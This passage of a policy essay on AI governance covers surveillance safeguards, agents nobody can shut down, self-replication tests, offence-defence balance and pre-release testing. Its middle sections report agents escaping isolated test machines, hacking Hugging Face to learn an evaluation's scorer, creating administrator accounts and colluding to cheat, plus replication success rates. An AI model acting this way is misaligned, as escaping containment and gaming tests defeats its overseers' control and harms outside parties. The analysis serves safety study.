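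A dispute in 2026 showed how a government might try to use a point of control for its own purposes. The US defence department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI made its own agreement with the department.

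The phrase "any lawful purpose" mattered because the law allows a lot. Anthropic pointed out that American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. An official would need a very long time to combine millions of such records into a profile of each person, but an AI system could do it quickly.

Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can resist, though the department could look for another supplier or run an open model itself. A licensing system might make refusal harder. If Anthropic had needed the government's permission to release each new model, officials could have delayed the next one until the company gave in. Preventing this would require a licensing authority independent of the departments that want to use the models.

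### A surveillance system on standby

Bostrom considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, in case a black ball appears with only hours or days of warning. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in homes that the authorities were allowed to activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for years, Sanchez wrote, but the cameras would be hard to remove and too useful to anyone who wanted to abuse them. Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building it is a risk.

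The risk of abuse accumulates each year the system is in place. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that a government would use it against its opponents, the chance of this happening within 50 years would be about 40 per cent. The benefit would come only if a black ball appeared during that time and the system, after years of disuse, worked well enough to stop it.

Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic, and so reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism. That is possible, but a frightened government could instead take over the careful project and drop its safeguards. The argument therefore works only if the safeguards are built in so deeply that a government could not remove them during an emergency.

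### Warrants, divided powers and narrow targets

Bostrom proposes a safeguard of this kind, which he calls structured transparency. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and an official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. He thinks cryptography might make this possible, but leaves open how likely it is to work in practice. A president would find it harder to abuse such a system if a court, a legislature and an outside body each held a key. But requiring more people to agree slows the response to an emergency, and a president who has already packed the court may control several of the keys. Dividing control among states would make the system even harder to capture.

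Warrants work well when the police already suspect someone, but mass monitoring software has to scan everyone before there is anything to show a judge. Reviewing eight million alarms a day, at ten minutes each, would also occupy about 300,000 judges full-time. In practice, judges would probably approve whatever the software recommended.

The most convincing reply is that the system could watch fewer people. Suppose a million customers order synthetic DNA and 100 of them are plotters. A system with the same error rates as before would find 99 of the plotters and raise about 1,000 false alarms. That is about 10 false alarms per plotter, down from 1,000, and the ratio improves only because plotters are more common in this group. Bostrom recommends starting with such measures. He also limits his case for stronger policing to acts that nearly everyone condemns, so it doesn't support a system that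 watches protesters.

For AI, the equivalent is to test only the few models that might have dangerous abilities. The testers would need access to the model and the developer's records, but not to anyone's conversations. They could answer to a court and publish their reasons, apart from details that would help an attacker. Testing is much less intrusive than monitoring every computer, but it has to happen before the model is published. It also fails if a developer in another country publishes an equally dangerous model without a test.

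## AI agents that no authority can shut down

If nobody tests a model, or the tests miss a danger, somebody may later have to stop it when it is already doing harm. This is hardest when the model works as an agent. An agent is a language model connected to software that passes its outputs to tools such as a web browser, feeds back the results and repeats this until the task is done. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for its user to type something, an agent can keep sending messages, writing programs and spending money for days without its owner's input.

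### Who can stop an agent

An agent needs new output from its model at every step, so whoever controls the computers that run the model can stop the agent. For a closed model, that is the developer or a cloud company working with it. The developer can close a customer's account without having to find the customer, or switch the model off for everybody, as Anthropic did after the government's order in June 2026.

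Only the person who runs the hardware, or somebody able to compel that person, can shut down an agent that uses an open-weight model. If the agent runs on rented machines, the police can go to the rental company, which can cut off the customer in minutes. If it runs in a private house, the police have to find the house, and the model's developer can't help them.

Victims can also lock an attacking agent out of their systems. That may end the attack, but the agent can still look for another target.

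To keep running without its operator, an agent would need a copy of the weights, hardware, money, and a way to avoid removal. Closed weights are a serious obstacle, because someone would have to steal them from a company that guards them, or the agent would have to keep buying access from a developer who could cut it off. Publishing the weights removes that obstacle but not the others. Hardware and money usually come from businesses, many of which check who their customers are.

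"An AI that nobody can shut down" can mean two different things. One is an agent whose owner refuses to stop it. A fraudster might keep one sending fake invoices, or a journalist might keep one publishing leaked documents in defiance of a court. Such an agent needs no special ability to keep itself running, because its owner pays the bills and restarts it when it crashes. Anyone with an open model and a suitable computer can run one today. But the authorities can fine, arrest or bargain with the owner if they find him.

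The phrase may also mean an agent that keeps running even though everyone, including whoever started it, wants it stopped. It would have to find its own hardware and money, and the police would have nobody to arrest. An agent of the first kind could become one of the second if its owner set up copies in several countries and then died or lost track of them.

### Tests of self-replication

AISI's *RepliBench* tests whether models have the skills to keep running without an operator. Its 86 tasks cover how an agent might obtain resources, get hold of model weights, copy itself onto new machines and stay there. The tasks use simulated banks and cloud companies where possible. The five models in the original study could rent machines and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. AISI concluded that they posed no credible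 threat of self-replication.

In December 2025, AISI reported results on 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 had succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models from the summer of 2025 succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where an agent would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent stages would get through all four only about 13 per cent of the time. The models were best at obtaining money and hardware, and worse at copying themselves onto the hardware and keeping their access to it. AISI had not seen any model try to replicate without being told to.

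Tests of separate skills can show that a model lacks one it needs, but they can't show that it could use them all in sequence. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested more of the sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). Its agents had to break into a vulnerable computer and install a working copy of a model that could then attack another. According to the paper's abstract, an agent using the open model Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts. An older open model more than four times as large succeeded in 6 to 19 per cent.

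Closed models did as well or better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 33 per cent. They had no access to their own weights, so they installed copies of Qwen instead. If this happened outside a laboratory, Anthropic could cut off the Claude agent that began the chain, but the Qwen copies would keep running. The ability to shut down a closed model therefore gives less control once good open models exist.

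In one run, copies of an AI agent spread from computer to computer through Canada, the United States, Finland and India, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Palisade's researchers said that shutting down such an agent would be very hard, because police in one country would need help from several others.

The experiment made replication much easier than it would normally be. The researchers told the models to replicate, gave them the tools and pointed them at deliberately insecure computers, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Outside experts told Live Science that a well-monitored company would probably notice hundreds of gigabytes moving across its network. They worried more about criminals using agents to speed up ordinary hacking. One of them, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, called the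 result "a worm with a planner attached" (a worm is a program that copies itself between computers). He also noted how fast the success rate had risen, from 6 to 81 per cent in a year for Anthropic's models.

Whether such copies would spread widely depends on how many successors each one produces before somebody removes it. With a 33 per cent success rate and one attempt each, every copy would produce a third of a successor on average, and the chain would soon die out. With four attempts each, it would grow. The success rate against well-maintained computers would be far lower, but an agent can try many of them. As in an epidemic, the chain shrinks as long as each copy averages less than one successor, so defenders don't have to secure every computer. The chain could still do a lot of damage before it died out.

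Companies' strongest internal models seem to have had similar limits in early 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined these models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to an unofficial summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found that agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments, but could not have made those deployments highly robust against people actively trying to shut them down.

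### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's closed models attacked another company, Hugging Face, without any human telling them to. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. It had turned off some safeguards so the test would show what the models could do, and it ran them on machines that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Some agents got around this isolation on July 8. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they had inferred they might find answers to the test.

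Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' records. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the attack did not improve their scores, because they had studied a published version of the scorer that differed from the one OpenAI was using.

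The agents were therefore not trying to survive or spread, but they acted against the wishes of the company running them. Their actions make AISI's finding that models had not replicated unprompted less reassuring than it was in 2025. An agent that breaks into other computers to pass a test might do the same to avoid being interrupted.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, according to a timeline by Dubach. When it disclosed the attack three days later, it knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 19, OpenAI's security software flagged unusual activity inside the company's network, and OpenAI began stopping the tests.

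The next day OpenAI connected this activity to the attack, informed Hugging Face and began containing the agents. Its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. By July 23 they had shut down the work involving the research model's family and locked away the weights, and on July 25 they stopped all training and use of the model. They found and shut down one more version on July 29.

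OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service, and the tests resumed two days later.

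OpenAI had full control of the models and the hardware, but it only began shutting down the agents on July 19, 11 days after they had reached the internet. Hugging Face had no control over either, but it ended the intrusion into its own systems on July 13. Defenders of open weights can fairly say that OpenAI's off switch did nothing to prevent this attack, and that Hugging Face's own security did more. The shutdown was still useful, because the agents had continued to attack OpenAI's own network after July 13 and nobody knows what they would have done next.

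Suppose instead that the research model had been public and a stranger had been running the agents. Hugging Face could still have locked them out, because it needed nobody's permission to secure its own systems. But no company could have taken the steps OpenAI took from July 20 onwards. Investigators who recognised the model would have learned almost nothing about who was using it, because anyone could have downloaded it and the developer would have had no records to search. They would have had to trace the attack to particular machines and get the owner to switch them off. OpenAI overlooked one version on its own computers until July 29, and nobody could have locked away the weights of a published model, because copies could be on thousands of strangers' computers.

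OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said that open models would soon have comparable abilities. If open models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, as AISI estimated, they would match OpenAI's July models between November 2026 and February 2027. These dates are rough because OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, which ordinary hacking tests may not measure.

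### What the hardware gives away

An agent that needs a lot of hardware is easier to find. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the company's model of the same name, one of the strongest open models, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. The accelerators (specialised AI chips) in many data centres have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so holding the model would take at least 18 of them. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, but different tokens need different parameters, so all 2.8 trillion normally have to be in memory.

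The real requirement is somewhat higher. Hyperstack, a company that rents out accelerators, measured the published files at 1,561 gigabytes, which would fill 20 of these chips, and the agent needs more memory to do its work. Hyperstack ran the model on 32 chips at $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day and $560,000 a year. A company or a criminal gang could afford this, and many agents could share the same machines, but an agent without an owner would have to earn or steal the money.

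A full copy of Kimi K3 is therefore most likely to be in a data centre, where somebody knows who pays for the machines. This helps the police mainly once they have a payment record or network address to follow. At up to 700 watts each, 32 such chips draw about 22 kilowatts, a tiny part of a large data centre's consumption. A customer who rents them to attack hospitals may look much like one who rents them to answer customers' questions, unless the rental company inspects what its customers are doing.

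People can also shrink the model by storing its parameters less precisely, which usually makes it less capable. One such version, QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, fits on a single server with eight accelerators. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* describes an 817-gigabyte version that runs on four linked desktop computers. Four such computers ran an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on less than 500 watts in total, according to Tenten's *How to Run Kimi K2.5 Locally on Mac Studio M3 Ultra*. Most microwave ovens use more power than that, so the electricity bill would not reveal that the owner was running the model.

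But those four computers produced only about 28 tokens a second, or roughly 20 words. That might be fast enough for one agent, but it would be far too slow for the roughly 1,200 agents involved in the events at OpenAI. Hiding a strong model at home is much easier than hiding a large number of agents using it. Hardware limits therefore protect better against harms that need many agents at once, such as attacks on hundreds of organisations, than against harms that need only one agent giving advice at length.

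The experts' point about conspicuous transfers applies mainly to large models. Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model, has 27 billion parameters, which at 4 bits each take up 13.5 gigabytes and fit on a good gaming graphics card. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the files for Kimi K3 would take about three and a half hours to send, but Qwen's would take less than two minutes.

Small models are less capable than large ones of the same date, but they improve quickly. In Palisade's tests, the newer Qwen model outperformed a much larger one. If Epoch AI is right that models for consumer graphics cards match frontier models within a year of their release, a gaming computer could run a model with the general ability of July's best public models by the summer of 2027. The police could then no longer narrow their search by hardware size.

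### Protection from a censor, or loss of the last remedy

An activist who runs an agent on an open model, perhaps to keep prisoners' families informed, doesn't have to fear that a censor will get a supplier to stop it. But she wants to be able to stop it herself, in case it starts sending the families false news. Her protection depends on who can stop the agent, and one that nobody could stop would be as dangerous to her as to anyone else. The makers of agent software could give owners a reliable stop command and limits on time and spending without giving governments any new power. That would help careful owners avoid accidents, but a malicious owner could remove the limits.

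Immunity from shutdown also hinders police trying to stop a harmful agent, and it may hinder them more than it hinders the censor. Suppose the authorities have an independent 95 per cent chance of finding and removing each copy of an agent. If 100 copies are helping the opposition, the authorities will remove about 95, and the censor has mostly won. But if the agent is so dangerous that one surviving copy would be enough to cause disaster, the police must remove all 100, and their chance of doing so is only about 0.6 per cent. This difference disappears for ordinary crime, because reducing 100 fraudulent agents to five would be a good result for the police too.

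Losing the ability to shut down an agent also matters more for some kinds of harm than others. A shutdown helps most when the damage continues for as long as the agent runs, as it would if agents kept attacking hospitals or breaking into new computers to copy themselves. It can't recall a virus that somebody has already released or get back stolen files.

Closed models have the opposite weakness, because a government can pressure the developer into shutting them down, as the June order to Anthropic showed. A law could limit when governments may order a shutdown, but a president intent on staying in power might ignore it.

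For now, the agents that matter most are those with owners. The tests give little reason to think that an agent based on an open model could pay for its own hardware and keep control of it while people tried to remove the agent. Police who find the owner can therefore usually stop the agent, though perhaps too late. If agents become able to do both, arresting the owner will no longer be enough to stop them.

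## Whether defence can keep pace with widely available attack capability

The authorities can't count on finding everyone who runs a dangerous model, so people's safety also depends on how well they can protect themselves. The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to carry out attacks compared with defending against them. Publishing a model's weights gives the model to both attackers and defenders, and the effect on safety depends on which side gains more.

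The July 2026 letter led by Microsoft and Amodei's reply for Anthropic gave different answers, but both could be right because they focused on different fields. The signatories argued that when hackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models. Amodei's main example was a pandemic virus.

### What happens when both sides improve

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of their models concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds and fixes D, each searching at random. On average, the attacker can then use

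A × (N − D) / N

flaws. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can use 9, because the defender has probably fixed only one of his ten. If each side finds 50, he can use 25. But if each finds 90, he is back to 9, and if each finds all 100, he has none. Better tools for both sides therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in ground invasions. A small army can't guard a whole border, so an invader can concentrate its troops at a gap, as Germany did in 1940 by going round France's Maginot Line. A large enough army leaves no gaps. The pattern appears when a defender can eventually cover every point of attack and an attack on a covered point usually fails. Missile defence probably doesn't work this way, because interceptors can't form an unbroken barrier around a ship. If the ship fires one interceptor at each missile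 and nine in ten hit, on average one missile gets through in an attack of 10, and 10 get through in an attack of 100.

The formula assumes that the two sides search independently. If they tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better, and with complete overlap the attacker has nothing left to exploit. A defender who runs the same open model as the attacker has a good chance of finding what the attacker will find. This is a security reason to publish weights, though an attacker can retrain their copy to search differently.

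A defender does better still with a stronger model than the attacker's. If the defender finds 90 flaws and the attacker finds 50, the attacker can use only 5, compared with 25 when both find 50. The signatories asked for comparable models, but defenders would be safer if they got the best models first.

The formula also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, although somebody still has to install the fix. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the hopeful result depends on companies investing in their defences. Suppose a hospital installs only 60 per cent of the available fixes. When each side finds 10 flaws, the attacker can use about 9 of them against the hospital, but when each finds 90, the attacker can use about 41. If the hospital installs half the fixes or fewer, better tools on both sides always help the attacker. The same advance could therefore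 make a hospital less safe while making a large software company safer.

### Whether a fix exists and can spread

In 2019 OpenAI temporarily withheld the weights of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse, and critics responded with arguments from computer security, where experts usually publish the flaws they find. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether those arguments apply to other fields. They considered what attackers and defenders would have known without a publication, how well each could use it, whether a defence exists, and how hard that defence is to spread.

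Attackers gain most from a publication if they are skilled enough to use its findings but not to have discovered them themselves. In biology, that may describe someone with a year or two of laboratory training better than it describes a novice or an expert virologist.

Software is an unusually easy case for defenders. Programmers can often write a patch (a small correction to the code) within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Some viruses, including HIV, still have no vaccine. Nuclear weapons are even harder to defend against. If someone had published methods of enriching uranium in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy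 each other's cities but no better able to protect their own.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant share of cases. They thought many misuses of AI would exploit ordinary habits, which nobody can patch. For instance, criminals had faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people can't easily stop trusting voices they recognise. Their judgement was sensible for the models of 2020. Today's models also find flaws in software, which can be patched, so for that use the same reasoning is more favourable to openness, at least where somebody installs the patches.

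### Hugging Face's defence with an open model

By the time the signatories published their letter, their claim about defenders had already had one real test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company responded to the attack by OpenAI's agents. An automated system that uses a language model to sort security alerts flagged the break-in. Staff then had to make sense of a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers.

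Safeguards on hosted models blocked the staff from analysing the log because it contained real attack commands, so they ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The model helped them work out in hours what would usually have taken days, including which passwords and keys the attackers had touched and which of their actions were decoys. Running it locally also kept those passwords inside the company during the analysis.

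Hugging Face credits the open model, GLM-5.2, only with analysing the attack afterwards. Some accounts give it too much credit, including *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), which reports that the company used it to detect the attack. The staff closed the hole, cancelled the stolen passwords and rebuilt the affected machines. They could have done this without GLM-5.2, though more slowly and with less idea of what the attackers had reached.

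GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models at hacking, and the agents it helped to investigate ran on some of OpenAI's strongest models. The case shows that defenders need a fairly good model that will carry out defensive work on request, but it doesn't show that the model must be as capable as the attackers'.

The developer of a closed model could also meet that need. The security company Vectra AI reports in *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* that OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access with fewer safeguards. Such a programme doesn't give that access to unapproved users, but defenders have to get approval before they are attacked and may have to send sensitive data to the supplier.

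Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further, telling Forlini that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open source is the fastest way to provide them. His company's business depends on open models, which is a reason for some caution, but its account of the blocked requests is specific and plausible. Hugging Face also had its own AI engineers and servers, and a small hospital with neither would get much less from the same model files.

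### Why biology may favour attackers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Having a better model than the attacker doesn't guarantee a better defence. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model.

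A single failure of defence can also do far more damage in biology than in cybersecurity. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the offence-defence balance can refer to how much damage an attack does as well as how difficult it is. A company can be hacked several times a year and stay in business, but one successful release of a virus might kill millions.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, but their reasoning helps show which defences are promising. A vaccine usually protects against one virus or a few related ones, and an attacker could choose among many, so vaccines alone can't cover every point of attack. But anything that cleans the air, or keeps people from inhaling airborne viruses, works against many viruses at once, including new ones.

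Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle whether a model favours attackers or defenders. Testers can find out what a model would do for an attacker, but defence also depends on how quickly factories would make a vaccine or schools would buy air filters, which testing a model can't show.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to deliberately speed up the development of protective technologies, and to prefer those that need no central controller. He called this programme d/acc, for defensive or decentralised acceleration, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The record of the *d/acc closing panel* (2024) at Devcon, an Ethereum conference, lists biological defence, security, "public epistemics" and physical resilience among the fields d/acc covers.

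In biology, the programme favours clean air, early detection of outbreaks and better vaccines. In cyber security, it includes encryption and software mathematically proven to lack certain flaws. "Public epistemics" means helping people judge what is true without appointing a censor. Buterin's example is the notes that users of the social network X attach to misleading posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Physical resilience includes local supplies of power and food that keep working when national networks fail.

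Most of these defences give a ruler no new power, which makes them attractive in a dispute about tyranny. An air filter, for example, protects people from a poisoner without recording what anyone says. If enough such defences worked, developers could publish stronger models without anyone having to build Bostrom's Panopticon.

In January 2025 Buterin wrote that if milder measures failed, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. That would require somebody to control a great many chips, so his last resort is a form of the central power he is trying to avoid.

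In 2026 Vitalik Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the chip company Extropic, who is known online as Beff Jezos and argues for pushing technology forward as fast as possible. According to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, Buterin's side still calls for more careful acceleration, to avoid concentrated power and loss of control over AI. The two men also discussed whether anyone can steer technological progress. Buterin's programme depends on someone being able to, because otherwise protective technologies will arrive before dangerous ones only by luck. Governments have steered progress before by funding it, as the United States did with Covid vaccines in 2020, but holding back dangerous technologies in the meantime is much harder.

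### Clean air and screened DNA

Ultraviolet light can disinfect the air in a room. In a hospital in Lima, researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. They reported in 2009 that 35 per cent of the animals became infected when the air was untreated, compared with about 10 per cent when ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling were on. During a measles epidemic in 1941, about 13 per cent of susceptible children caught the disease in classrooms with ultraviolet lamps near Philadelphia, compared with 54 per cent in classrooms without them. Later trials at other schools found much less benefit, perhaps because the children also infected one another on buses and at home.

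Those later trials show how much depends on coverage. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, half of those infections happen in rooms with lamps, and the lamps prevent 73 per cent of them, as in Lima. Each person would then infect about 1.9 others, so the epidemic would slow but keep growing. If masks and other measures halved the remaining infections, the number would fall below one and the outbreak would shrink. Clean air can therefore succeed as a defence without reaching every building, provided enough people use it along with other measures.

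Companies that make synthetic DNA can also protect the public by checking orders for dangerous sequences and refusing suspicious customers. But in a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made public in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that they had used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software would miss many of them. After a patch, the software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Screening can be accurate, but many suppliers have not screened well, and an attacker needs only one such supplier.

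Screening is also more like missile defence than clean air, because more attempts lead to more failures. If it stops 97 per cent of attempts, 3 out of 100 get through, and 30 out of 1,000. An open model that made attempts ten times as common would therefore make failures ten times as common, if the success rate of screening stayed the same.

Screening DNA orders is also not decentralised in Buterin's sense. It works only while customers have to go through a limited number of suppliers, and some authority has to make all those suppliers screen orders, including the ones abroad. Laboratories can already buy machines to make short pieces of DNA themselves. Still, a rule for DNA suppliers gives a government far less power over its opponents than a rule about who may run an AI model.

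### Adaptation buffers

Most of these defences take time to build. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner argues for building them during the lag between the best models and widely available ones. She calls this lag an adaptation buffer, a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, agrees that AI could make massive attacks much easier and that even one could be catastrophic. But she thinks a permanent effort to keep the capability from spreading would be oppressive and ineffective, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. She compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a plot of land, since ordinary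 soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner argues that this doesn't settle the matter in favour of open release, because the danger remains. To lengthen the buffer, she proposes that developers delay the release of open models with new dangerous abilities and that researchers forecast those abilities earlier. Governments would use the time for measures such as helping power companies improve their security, stockpiling protective equipment and building the capacity to make vaccines quickly. She offers these as a sketch and says she isn't an expert in either field.

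Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made a similar proposal a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They wanted societies to reduce the harm an AI capability would cause at a given level of spread, because controlling the spread gets harder as more developers become able to build advanced models.

### Resilience against nonproliferation

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should rely mainly on resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them, rather than on nonproliferation, which means restricting who has the technology. They developed the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They say nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single barrier. If somebody discovers a much cheaper way to train models, that barrier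 fails, and a society that relied on it has no other defence. Resilience spreads the defences across many institutions.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to find flaws on a scale no person could match. Yet fuzzers became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan also recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it, though encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

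Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions were rough. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. People could live with those attacks, but a similar period of attacks with engineered viruses might kill more people than any war. For biology, they want governments to screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials. This is sensible, but much of it is nonproliferation applied to materials instead of models.

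They acknowledge that governments have done so little about resilience because it requires legislatures to provide money and many agencies to work together, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. But if a government doesn't improve, its citizens will have neither restrictions on models nor the defences meant to replace them.

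### What four months allows

Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, which gives a rough length for the buffer. That is enough time to write most software patches, if defenders can use the stronger closed models to look for flaws, but not always enough to install them. In March 2017 Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows. Eight weeks later the WannaCry worm used that flaw to disrupt about a third of the hospital trusts in England, many of which had not updated their computers. Some machines in hospitals and power stations run for decades on software that nobody updates.

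A school can set up a portable air filter in an afternoon, but equipping a whole country takes much longer. In January 2022, nearly two years into the Covid pandemic, the British government promised 7,000 more air-cleaning units for England's more than 20,000 schools, most of which have many classrooms. Unless a government has already ordered the equipment, four months will barely be enough time to agree on who will fund it.

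Vaccines take longer still. Amodei estimates several years, based on Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine programme. That is too long for the first doses, since Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested Covid vaccine less than 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. It is about right for protecting most people, since it took until late 2021 for half the world's population to receive a dose.

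Nobody can make a vaccine against a particular engineered virus before knowing what it is, so developers couldn't start on one even if they were warned four months before the attack. An international coalition that funds vaccines aims to have one ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If cases doubled every week, 100 infections would become about 2 million in that time. People would have to rely on masks, clean air and distance until the vaccine arrived, and governments would need to have bought the equipment beforehand.

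The buffer for biology may already be running out. Toner judged in 2025 that it had already begun, because models were close to helping novices make known pathogens. If open models have since reached the level that worried her, a government that begins preparing now is starting late.

### When defence answers Bostrom

A good enough defence against a particular technology removes the need for Bostrom's remedies, because attackers who keep trying no longer cause devastation. But the defence has to be feasible, affordable and in place before the attack.

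Whether defence is feasible depends on the technology. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" world, nobody has a defence that would save a city, and no buffer, however long, would help. Defence against respiratory viruses looks more hopeful, since even imperfect measures can stop an epidemic if together they bring the number of new infections per case below one.

Money is probably not the main obstacle to cleaner air in rich countries. Bostrom assumes his Panopticon would cost $140 per person per year. That is $4,200 a year for a class of 30, enough to buy several portable air filters. But building owners pay for the filters while visitors get most of the benefit, so many owners will not buy them without a subsidy or a rule requiring them. Poor countries might need help to pay, and an epidemic that kept spreading there would threaten everyone else.

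Timing is the hardest condition to meet. A dangerous ability usually appears first in a closed model, where testers can find it months before it spreads to open models. In Bostrom's story of the glass-and-battery bomb, by contrast, nobody has any warning. Defenders would also have no warning if an open model were the first to have the ability, or if someone discovered a technique that made models already on people's computers much more dangerous. Toner mentions the second possibility herself, and says she doesn't like humanity's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years.

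## Releasing some models and withholding others

Defences against some dangers will be ready long before defences against others, so it makes sense to decide whether to publish a model based on what it can do. Nearly everyone would let a developer publish a model that drafts business letters, but few would want it to publish one that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus. People disagree about who should sort the models, what tests they should use, and who should keep the models that fail.

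### Testing before release

The simplest rule is mandatory testing, which Amodei proposed in his July 2026 statement for Anthropic. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). He welcomes industry proposals that would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He doesn't specify who would run the tests or what result would stop a release.

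The NTIA, an agency that advises the American president on telecommunications, proposed something similar in 2024. It recommended that the government set criteria for which models need testing before anyone makes their weights widely available. Two years later, the White House left open-weight models out of its voluntary review.

A case described in Tech Policy Press shows that this exemption can have odd results. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because an outside testing company made a mistake, and it altered another company's systems. In August 2026 Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version. Publishing them would exempt the model from the White House review, even though Meta could no longer withdraw it if it had the same fault.

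A compulsory test can also fail because the tester has too little power. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without the evaluation. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's staff and equipment. The institute suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private testers, since there are only about five frontier laboratories.

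Even a powerful tester will make mistakes. If five dangerous models are tested in a year, and the test has an independent 90 per cent chance of catching each one, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one passes. A developer can correct such a mistake if the model is closed, but not if it has published the weights. It would therefore be reasonable to demand a wider margin of safety from open models, and to test them after training away their refusals, since any user could do the same.

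### Tiers and schedules

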